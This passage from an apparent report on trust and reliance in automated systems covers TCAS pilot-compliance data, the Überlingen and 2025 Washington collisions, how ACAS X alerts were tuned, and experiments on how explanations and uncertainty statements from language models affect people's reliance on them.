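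The reliability of TCAS therefore depends on what pilots do, and a single figure for it means little without the assumed pilot response. The figure of 0.23 is also worse than the 0.125 for encounters in which only one aircraft has TCAS. The two figures come from different models of different airspace, so the comparison may mean nothing. But a plausible reason for the difference is that TCAS coordinates its advisories on the assumption that both crews will follow them, so a crew that doesn't can make the other crew's maneuver ineffective.

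### How often pilots follow advisories

In aviation, compliance means flying the aircraft as the advisory instructs. Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 advisory events around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006, and Kuchar and Drumm report how pilots responded to advisories to climb. In only 13 per cent of cases did pilots respond in the way the design of TCAS is based on, by starting within five seconds and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. In 63 per cent of cases, they manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they went the opposite way.

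The radar reported positions only every five seconds, so it could only roughly time a five-second response. Boston also had far more advisories than European airports, with one for every 116 flight hours. This is partly because American controllers often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye in good weather, for instance when landing on parallel runways, and TCAS can't take account of that.

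A later study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), used radar data that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, collected over a year in the busiest part of European airspace. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 of these because the radar messages did not include the vertical speed limit that pilots were supposed to keep to. Pilots were following 391 of the other 1,032 (38 per cent) eight seconds after the advisory.

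That figure comes from a strict method, which checks only whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed within eight seconds. Even a pilot who responds perfectly can fail this test, because an aircraft in level flight needs about three seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, the aircraft will be slightly short of that speed at eight seconds. After some experts raised this problem, the researchers added a second method, which checks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it should have by then, assuming a five-second reaction and normal acceleration.

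| Method and time after the advisory | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | Not separated | 34% | 5% |
| Strict, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | Not separated | 17% | 11% |
| Strict, 16 seconds | 58% | 11% | Not separated | 11% | 20% |
| Second method, 8 seconds | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Second method, 12 seconds | 54% | 28% | 6% | 1% | 11% |

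The two methods differ most in how they count opposite responses, which are the most dangerous. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories told pilots to level off. In a typical case, an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned altitude, another is flying 1,000 feet above that altitude, and TCAS has no information about whether the first will level off in time. An aircraft that was climbing at 2,000 feet per minute may still be climbing eight seconds later, although its pilot has begun to level off. The strict method counts this as an opposite response, while the second method does so only if the pilot made the climb steeper. The international federations of pilots and controllers nevertheless took the strict figure literally. Their joint reminder, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, warned that in 34 per cent of cases pilots "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction", although very few of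 them had done so.

Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many opposite responses, but say only flight recorder data could show which method is better. Airlines have this data but seldom share it. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, gives the results of both methods side by side in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, which it last updated in March 2025.

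The later time points also need careful reading, because each row of the table covers only the advisories still in force. By the strict method, compliance rose from 38 per cent at 8 seconds to 55 per cent at 12, mainly because pilots who had been told to level off had finished doing so. The further rise to 58 per cent at 16 seconds reflects a change in the mix of advisories rather than better compliance. Advisories to climb or descend, which pilots follow least often, tend to be short, so fewer of them were left. If pilots had followed each type of advisory exactly as often at 16 seconds as at 12, the overall figure would still have risen to 58 per cent.

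By either method, compliance with advisories to climb or descend was not much above a third at any time point. Some of the pilots who did not comply were moving in the right direction, but of the 38 aircraft that were flying level when they got such an advisory, 24 showed no measurable response after eight seconds. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) points out that the radar picks up advisories with a delay, so the eight seconds could have been as many as 11.

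Other sources give much higher figures. NBAA (2012), the American business aviation association, reported that pilots complied with 65 to 70 per cent of advisories that required a manoeuvre. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* describes a voluntary EUROCONTROL survey of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries, whose answers implied that they had failed to follow only about 11 per cent. Pilots may be reluctant to report their own lapses. Many may also believe they complied when a radar track would show that they responded late or too gently, because a pilot who climbs at 800 feet per minute after seven seconds has still followed the advisory in the ordinary sense.

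### Putting reliability and compliance together

Kuchar and Drumm's two risk ratios make it possible to estimate how much protection remains when some pilots don't comply. Let q be the probability that a pilot follows an advisory. Suppose that both aircraft have TCAS, that the two crews act independently, and that TCAS gives no protection if neither complies. Then

overall risk ratio = q² × 0.02 + 2q(1 − q) × 0.23 + (1 − q)² × 1

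The three terms cover encounters in which both crews comply, only one does, and neither does. The table shows how many of every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without TCAS still happen with it.

| Compliance | Both crews complied | Only one did | Neither did | Total | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 18.1 | 21.9 | 2.5 | 42.4 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 16.2 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 67.6 | 0.07 |
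| 80% | 12.8 | 73.6 | 40.0 | 126.4 | 0.13 |

At 80 per cent compliance, only about a tenth of the remaining near collisions happen when both crews comply. Halving the risk in those encounters, from 0.02 to 0.01, would prevent 6.4 of the 126.4 near collisions, or 5 per cent. Raising compliance from 80 to 95 per cent would prevent 84, or two-thirds. Kuchar and Drumm's own simulations of collisions over Europe also show that safety rises sharply with compliance.

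Which row describes real pilots depends on how effective a weak response is. By EUROCONTROL's second method, 59 per cent of pilots had responded at least as strongly as required after eight seconds, and another 31 per cent had responded weakly. Counting weak responses as full ones gives 90 per cent compliance and a risk ratio of about 0.07, while counting them as no response gives 59 per cent compliance and a ratio of 0.29. The true ratio is presumably between these, and a simulation with realistic delays could narrow the range.

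The assumption that crews act independently is probably too optimistic, because in clear weather both crews are more likely to see each other and ignore their advisories. In the extreme case, if the crews always do the same thing, 80 per cent compliance gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.22 instead of 0.13. However, crews who can see each other are less likely to collide, so ignoring an advisory together may be less dangerous than the formula implies.

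The formula also covers only some encounters. In 84 per cent of the encounters in the EUROCONTROL data, only one aircraft received an advisory, either because the other had no TCAS or because one manoeuvre was enough. If only one aircraft has TCAS, nobody else can make up for a pilot who ignores an advisory. With the 8-fold reduction that Katz and colleagues report, the risk ratio for such encounters is 0.17 at 95 per cent compliance and 0.30 at 80 per cent.

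### The Überlingen collision

The formula leaves out the worst case, in which a pilot does the opposite of the advisory. On the night of 1 July 2002, after a series of problems and errors in air traffic control, a DHL cargo plane and a Russian airliner were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, the Russian crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the DHL crew received one to descend.

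The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS soon issued more urgent advisories, "increase descent" to the DHL crew and "increase climb" to the Russian crew. About 35 seconds after the first advisories, the aircraft collided above the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing both advisories, since the Russian crew were already descending and the DHL crew had followed theirs. Kuchar and Drumm explain why it did not. Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address, the Russian one, could start a reversal. Its TCAS unit was still calculating what would happen if the crew climbed. Until the last few seconds, a climb would have kept the aircraft apart, so the unit did not start a reversal even though the aircraft was descending. Giving the DHL aircraft priority would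 probably not have helped, because the rules also prevented a reversal when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout.

Researchers then searched European records and found ten collisions or near misses, including Überlingen, in which one crew flew opposite to an advisory and TCAS did not reverse it. EUROCONTROL estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about every four years. European researchers proposed that TCAS check whether the aircraft is moving as instructed and, if not, base its predictions on the aircraft's current vertical speed. They also proposed dropping the 100-foot rule.

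Lincoln Laboratory tested these changes on simulated encounters in which one crew ignored its advisory. Where the changes made a difference, they increased the distance between the aircraft in 92 per cent of cases. They prevented a near collision in 22 per cent and caused one in 2 per cent. Version 7.1 of TCAS, now mandatory in Europe, includes the changes.

Designers can therefore reduce the harm from non-compliance without changing what pilots do. In the calculation above, with 80 per cent compliance, halving the risk when only one crew complies would cut the total risk by 29 per cent, almost six times as much as halving the risk when both crews comply.

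Pilots' procedures now give an advisory priority over a controller's instruction, but similar incidents have happened since. In June 2011, a business jet over Switzerland got an advisory to climb, but its crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. The jet passed an Airbus with 50 feet of vertical and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. The pilots were experienced managers at their company, and investigators could not explain their actions. That November, a Finnair crew continued to descend despite an advisory to climb, and reported that they could see the other aircraft the whole time. In that case, TCAS did reverse the other crew's advisory from a descent to a climb.

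### Whether non-compliance shows distrust

The radar data do not establish that many pilots distrust TCAS. Michalski and Drozdowski did not look into the reasons for non-compliance, which cannot be determined from a radar track. The Russian crew at Überlingen had two contradictory instructions and followed the human controller's, while the Finnair crew had information that TCAS lacked. Another pilot may trust TCAS completely but react too slowly.

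In the EUROCONTROL pilot survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45 per cent of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In another 15 per cent, the advisory ended before the pilots could respond, and in 11 per cent they were close to the ground. Pilots could have any of these reasons and still trust TCAS in general.

Sources disagree on whether seeing the other aircraft is a good reason to disregard an advisory. Under international standards, pilots should follow every advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Not Followed* explains that a crew in complex traffic may not be aware of the whole situation, and the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. According to NBAA, American rules allow pilots to disregard an advisory once they have definitely seen the other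 aircraft. Disregarding an advisory for this reason could therefore be correct procedure in the United States but a violation elsewhere.

The survey doesn't necessarily explain why pilots didn't follow advisories in the radar study, because the two cover different situations. About 46 per cent of the ignored advisories in the survey happened below 3,000 feet, compared with about 3 per cent of the advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski assessed. Pilots are more likely to see other aircraft at low altitude, where closing speeds are lower. But compliance in the radar study was poor at higher altitudes too, where it should have been clearly better if sightings explained the results. By the strict method, pilots followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet.

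Many of the slow responses at high altitude may simply occur because pilots told to level off often know they are about to do so anyway, at the altitude the controller assigned. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that these pilots tend to wait until they reach that altitude. Pilots also have little practice with real advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski found about one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year will get one roughly once a decade.

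Almost all advisories turn out to have been unnecessary. Kuchar and Drumm estimated that Europe would have about one mid-air collision every three years without TCAS. In the EUROCONTROL data, which covered only part of Europe, crews received advisories in 1,084 encounters in a single year. At most about one encounter in 3,000 would therefore have ended in a collision without TCAS, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two figures come from different years. Kuchar and Drumm reasonably worry that unnecessary alerts will make pilots distrust the system, but neither they nor EUROCONTROL measured trust.

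A well-informed pilot should therefore think it very unlikely that any particular advisory is preventing a collision, but should follow it anyway. Following 3,000 advisories means making 3,000 small changes of altitude, while ignoring them all could destroy two aircraft and kill everyone on board. Because these consequences are so unequal, compliance shouldn't be expected to match confidence, and a low compliance rate can't show that confidence is too low. A high rate wouldn't prove that pilots trust TCAS either, since the rules require them to follow it regardless. To find out how much pilots trust it, researchers would have to ask them for estimates that can be checked, such as how many near collisions out of 100 TCAS would prevent if both crews followed its advisories (about 98, according to the simulations).

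## What pilots need to be told during a collision alert

A resolution advisory from TCAS reaches the pilot 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, which is enough time to fly a manoeuvre but not to weigh up the reasons for it. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), cites a US Federal Aviation Administration estimate that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot will start to follow its instruction within five seconds. The instruction saves time because the pilot doesn't have to find the other aircraft or choose a manoeuvre. Explaining why TCAS selected a climb rather than a descent would use up the time saved.

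Pilots also have tasks before and after the manoeuvre, and these call for different information.

| Task | Time available | What the pilot needs to know | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the other aircraft | From the traffic alert, 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision | Where to look | The words "traffic, traffic" and a symbol on a display |
| Fly the manoeuvre | 15 to 35 seconds | Which way to go and how fast | A spoken command, and red and green arcs on the vertical speed scale |
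| Judge whether the alert was warranted | Days or weeks | Where both aircraft were going, and what triggers an alert | Training and incident data |

In field trials that the NTSB cites, traffic alerts made pilots' visual search for other aircraft about eight times as effective. Without an alert, an aircraft on a collision course is easy to miss because it hardly moves across the windscreen. But the spoken alert, "traffic, traffic", gives no position, so the pilot has to look down at the display before looking out. The display shows the other aircraft's rough position and relative height, but usually not which way it is heading, so pilots have to work that out by watching the symbol move.

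The pilot flies the manoeuvre by moving the vertical speed out of the red arc and into the green one. The spoken command gives the direction. "Level off, level off" states the action, but version 7.0 of TCAS had a command, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", that required pilots to find the direction on the instrument.

Occasionally the safest manoeuvre is to pass through the other aircraft's altitude, for example by climbing when the other aircraft is above. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the command then includes the word "crossing", because pilots might otherwise think that an instruction to fly towards the danger was a mistake. The word doesn't justify the manoeuvre, but it partly serves as an explanation by letting pilots know that the crossing is deliberate. This fits the finding by Mueller and colleagues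 that explanations become useful when something surprises the user.

Reasons are most useful after the event or in training, when pilots have time to take them in. Pilots' knowledge of TCAS can have gaps. After a collision in Washington in January 2025, investigators asked five pilots from the airline involved at what altitude TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories, and only one knew. The sample is tiny, but this was the limit that mattered in the accident. The airline's simulator also couldn't reproduce alerts in which TCAS has no direction for the other aircraft, so pilots learned about them only in the classroom.

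### Simulator experiments

A traffic display might help pilots fly the manoeuvre as well as find the traffic. *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) reports an early test of this, in which 16 airline crews each flew eight short flights in a Boeing 727 simulator. Four crews flew without TCAS. The others had TCAS with either no traffic display, a display that showed traffic only during a conflict, or one that showed it all the time.

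Peak overshoot of the commanded vertical speed averaged 2,272 feet per minute for crews with no traffic display, 1,221 for crews who saw traffic during a conflict, and 1,317 for those who saw it continuously. In a standard climb of 1,500 feet per minute, crews would have briefly reached nearly 3,800 without the display and about 2,700 or 2,800 with it.

This evidence for the display is weaker than it looks because it concerns only momentary peaks. The three groups did not differ in how quickly they responded, how far they overshot across the whole manoeuvre, or how much altitude they gained or lost. Only 12 crews had TCAS, so one crew that flew roughly could have accounted for much of the difference in peaks, and the study could easily have missed moderate differences in the other measures.

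Before TCAS had issued any advisory, crews also used the displays to manoeuvre away from aircraft they couldn't see. This did no obvious harm in the simulator, where no aircraft came within 200 feet vertically and 1,000 feet horizontally of one using TCAS. But Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that the display shows the direction of other aircraft imprecisely and that pilots now have instructions not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. Information that designers provide for one task can change how people do another, and a test of only how crews responded to advisories would have missed this.

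The instructions researchers give pilots can also affect the results of such experiments. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which airline pilots flew a simulator with a full version of TCAS, in busy traffic that a controller was directing into Dallas-Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement, whereas international standards require pilots to follow almost every advisory. The pilots may therefore have been more willing to depart from advisories than they would be at work.

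### Nuisance alerts

Pilots learn from experience that alerts rarely matter. The International Civil Aviation Organization calls an advisory unnecessary if the system worked to specification but there was no risk of collision. In *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, Olszta and Olson (2011) examined 36,689 advisories recorded around five American cities and regions. About two-thirds came from aircraft passing roughly 500 feet apart vertically, a normal and legal distance in the United States when one is flying by visual rules. TCAS issues an advisory if it expects the aircraft to be close horizontally and less than 600 feet apart vertically (more at high altitude). Another 7 per cent came from aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet above or below another.

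About four-fifths of these advisories required the pilot only to reduce a climb or descent or to keep the present vertical speed. TCAS's designers intended the instruction to keep the present vertical speed as a warning not to stray towards an aircraft 500 feet away. An advisory can therefore be useful even when it is unnecessary by the official definition, but a pilot who doesn't know about the 600-foot threshold may well take it for a malfunction.

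Like Kuchar and Drumm, Katz and colleagues warn that nuisance alerts can lead pilots to distrust advisories. Each alert that comes to nothing gives pilots a little more reason to expect the same of the next one. Removing some of the unnecessary alerts would not change this much. By the earlier estimate, at most about one in 3,000 encounters with an advisory would otherwise have ended in a collision. If engineers halved the number of alerts without losing any necessary ones, the figure would still be at most about one in 1,500.

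The best figures on how people respond to such alerts come from air traffic controllers, who have a separate warning system on the ground. The NTSB cites a study of 607 of their conflict alerts, of which an estimated 81 to 87 per cent were nuisances. Controllers near airports didn't respond to 44 per cent of the alerts, and none of those cases led to an error. Ignoring an alert was often the right decision, but controllers who get used to doing so may also ignore one that matters. In Washington, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. He took about six seconds to respond to the last alert, but he was talking to another helicopter when it began, so the delay doesn't show that he had stopped taking alerts seriously.

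### How engineers tuned ACAS X

Engineers designed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a successor to TCAS, partly to reduce nuisance alerts. The rules in TCAS are so entangled that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, though it contained only a few changes. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. The version for airliners describes each situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the current advisory and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for every possible advisory, including none. ACAS X checks the table once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty.

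A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest:

expected cost of an advisory = penalty for issuing it + Σ (probability of each next situation × lowest expected cost from there)

The probabilities allow for unexpected manoeuvres by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond late. Engineers set a very large penalty for a near mid-air collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

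Some invented numbers show how the penalties work. Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 points and an alert costs 20. If the risk of a near collision is 0.1 per cent without an alert and 0.02 per cent with one, silence costs 10 points and an alert costs 20 + 2 = 22, so the system stays silent. A few seconds later the risks are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Silence now costs 100 points and an alert 30, so the system alerts. If engineers had set the penalty for an alert at 100, the alert would cost 110 and the system would still wait. (The real calculation also takes account of the chance to alert later.)

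Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning ACAS X over 15 months. The first version was safer than TCAS in simulation, but no pilot would have accepted it. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still didn't resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, so the system could never reverse twice in the same encounter. They also added a penalty that grew with the change in vertical speed an advisory required, and they discouraged crossings unless the aircraft were closing fast vertically.

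| Compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | Lower | 59% lower |
| All advisories | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times more | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer |

Advisories that grew stronger during an encounter became 6 per cent more common, because ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction that seems safe. Later FAA studies, which NTSB cites, reported a 20 per cent improvement in safety and a 65 per cent reduction in alerts.

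Holland and colleagues say that ensuring pilots' trust was an important goal, but they measured it mainly by counting reversals and crossings in simulations. Doshi-Velez and Kim would call this a functionally grounded evaluation, in which a computed score is used in place of people's responses. The score has some basis, since pilots had singled out reversals and crossings as a problem when TCAS was new. The team also had a flight simulator where people could try out the timing of alerts. But the computer simulations assumed that pilots respond in the standard way, so they can't show whether fewer reversals lead to better compliance.

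Flight tests came next. The first, planned for August 2013, had 12 types of encounter, including conflicts with several aircraft and with aircraft using TCAS. Scripted encounters can confirm that the equipment issues the right advisory in a real aircraft. They are less useful for assessing trust, because the test pilots expect a conflict, whereas an airline pilot may not have had an advisory for years.

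### Acceptance without an account of the reasoning

ACAS X is a useful test of whether people will accept a system that gives no reasons. Nobody wrote the entries in its table, and it would not help a pilot to know that a descent carries a penalty of 30 points and giving no alert a penalty of 100. The version for airliners uses the same advisories as TCAS, so a pilot need not know which system is on board. Regulators have accepted it on this basis. The technical standard was ready in 2018, and the European Union recognised it in March 2025.

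When the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, no airline was regularly using the system, so there were no compliance figures to compare with those for TCAS as a measure of pilots' acceptance. The record so far supports only the conclusion that regulators will approve such a system after enough testing, even though pilots are given no explanation of its reasoning.

The engineers did need explanations. They plotted slices of the table to see which advisory ACAS X would choose at each altitude and time. One plot showed that when two level aircraft approach each other 500 feet apart, TCAS always issues an advisory and ACAS X never does. The engineers also went through hundreds of individual encounters, looking for behaviour that pilots would find strange. The plots served as global explanations and the encounters as local ones, and both helped the engineers decide which penalties to change.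 Testing showed how often the system reversed its advice, but someone had to look at the encounters to judge whether each reversal was reasonable.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet had TCAS, but the helicopter did not. The investigators' main findings were that a helicopter route ran too close to a runway approach and that controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. They listed the limits of the alerting equipment as a contributing factor.

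TCAS worked as designed. It doesn't issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below about 900 feet, and the jet was lower than that. The crew heard only "traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before the collision, and the recorders suggest they saw the helicopter about one second before impact. Designers set the limit to prevent nuisance alerts, because early versions of TCAS reacted to aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit.

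The investigators simulated what the crew would have heard with ADS-B In equipment, which receives the satellite-derived position, altitude and speed that other aircraft broadcast using ADS-B Out. The helicopter was not broadcasting, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar.

| Time before the collision | What the jet's crew heard | What they would have heard with ADS-B In |
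|---|---|---|
| 59 seconds | Nothing | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" |
| 35 seconds | Nothing | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" |
| 19 seconds | "Traffic, traffic" | |

The longer message tells pilots to look straight ahead and down, so they can start searching without first checking the display. It would also have come 40 seconds earlier. The simulation can't separate the benefit of the wording from that of the extra time, and it doesn't show that the crew would have found the helicopter, whose lights were hard to pick out against the city's lights. The field trials compared searching with and without an alert, so they don't show how much the added detail helps either. An experiment could test this by alerting two groups of pilots at the same moment, giving only one group the added detail, and timing how long they take to see the other aircraft.

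How information reaches the pilot matters. The helicopter's crew carried tablets with an app that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets couldn't receive sound from the tablets, and Army pilots told investigators that flying low along the route was too demanding for them to watch a screen strapped to a thigh.

Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop ACAS X, also simulated the encounter with a lower limit for resolution advisories. Allowing TCAS to issue them down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 65 per cent. ACAS X with the same change cut it by more than 90 per cent, but with its present limit its only benefit would have been a traffic alert eight seconds earlier, according to Wagner. These simulations assumed that pilots follow every advisory after five seconds, which the radar studies of compliance suggest is optimistic.

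### Where the recommendations stand

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the board's 50 recommendations. The board asks the FAA to change spoken traffic alerts so that they give the other aircraft's clock position, relative altitude and range, and say whether it is climbing or descending. It also recommends display symbols that show which way traffic is heading, ADS-B In with audible alerts wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory, ACAS X on new and existing airliners, and a study of whether its altitude limits could safely be lower. The board also wants the FAA to notify those involved promptly after a resolution advisory, while the data still exist, which would help pilots judge whether the alert was warranted.

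Progress has been slow. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told Congress that it could not support a House bill, the ALERT Act, as introduced. The bill provided for the new wording of traffic alerts, but in a section-by-section comparison the NTSB called for a firmer requirement and objected that the bill did not fully cover existing TCAS equipment. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reported that in September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In. The FAA had not said whether it would propose a rule.

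On 17 November 2026, House and Senate leaders agreed in principle that aircraft with ADS-B Out must also carry ADS-B In (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The pilots' union wants the equipment built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts, instead of portable devices like the helicopter crew's tablets. The agreement was not yet law, and negotiators had still not settled the rules for military aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Cruz Says Congress ‘Very Close’ to Finalizing ADS-B In Mandate*).

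## How explanations change trust and reliance

A loan officer or a doctor usually has a few minutes to weigh a system's reasons, whereas a pilot responding to a collision alert has no time to do so. For the loan officer or doctor, a designer can show the system's output alone, add a reason for it, state how uncertain it is, supply evidence that the user can check, or make the user think before the output appears.

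Whether an explanation helps depends partly on the mistakes users already make. An explanation that only makes users more likely to accept outputs can help those who reject too many correct ones, but it harms those who already accept too many incorrect ones.

### Showing only the output

When people see only a system's output, they judge it by what they know about the subject and what they have seen or heard of the system. This can lead to severe underreliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked on a difficult task alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation as well. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past. People were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent with the answer and 48.8 per cent with the explanation added. If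 the AI was as accurate in the test as before, always accepting its answer would have raised their accuracy by another 26 percentage points.

The explanation did not narrow that gap, although participants became more confident over the three stages. But the published test statistics imply that the experiment had only about 27 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Experience can correct underreliance if people find out which outputs were right. Gor and colleagues studied quiz teams that got this feedback during play. When a team's two AI systems disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later. Each round had its own theme, so part of the rise may come from differences in the questions. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, participants judged assessments of skin lesions without such feedback, and their trust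 came no closer to the model's accuracy over 15 cases.

An output alone can therefore be enough for users who get prompt feedback, or who should always follow the system because it is much better than they are. Other users cannot tell a wrong output from a right one unless they already know the answer.

### Adding a reason

An explanation can expose a mistake to someone who has information the model lacks. In an invented example from Tomsett and colleagues, an analyst sees from the explanation that a model identified an enemy vehicle by its camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so doubts the identification. But people may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and accept the output without evaluating the explanation.

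Early experiments mostly found the second effect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions but corrected its large errors less than people who could not, perhaps because they had too much to look at. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed their experiment with law school admission questions.

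Language models have made the problem more pressing because they give reasons by default. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers, and a fictional assistant called Theta suggested one, which was wrong half the time. Each suggestion came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

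The first two columns of figures below are from the paper. The last two apply those rates to a model that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and to one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy, model 50% right | People's accuracy, model 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
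| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised users' agreement with the model's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5. The added agreement is more useful when the model is usually right.

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. In everyday use, people would probably reject more wrong answers than the table suggests.

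*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI's predictions more when they came with explanations, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions. People distinguished right from wrong predictions best when they saw no explanation, and accuracy differed little between the groups. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating with a plan fixed in advance.

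Explanations might help more if people saw them only when they were about to reject the system's advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests this idea by showing explanations that support the AI's answer when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance. Such a system has to detect low trust correctly and recognise when it is justified. Otherwise it would show users explanations supporting an answer just after they had noticed it was wrong.

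An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong. One of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanations contradicted themselves in this way, and 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanations were consistent.

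The contradictions arose by chance in three of the twelve explanations, and Kim and colleagues did not vary them experimentally. Those three wrong answers may have been less believable than the other nine. A better test would show everyone the same wrong answer, with a consistent explanation for some people and a contradictory one for others. If the effect is real, software could highlight contradictions, but it would miss explanations that are consistent but false.

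### Stating how uncertain the system is

A language model often has useful information about its own reliability that its explanations do not convey. Steyvers and colleagues compared three models' internal probabilities for their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's confidence scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right far more often than they were.

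In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", which strongly affected people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's own probability, to estimate what would happen if models always chose their words accurately. People's confidence in those cases was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

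Their decisions did not improve, though, because participants who doubted the model's answer rarely had a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time. A statement of uncertainty is more useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask a colleague or leave the question open. The simulation did not test people who had used an honest model for weeks and learned what its phrases mean.

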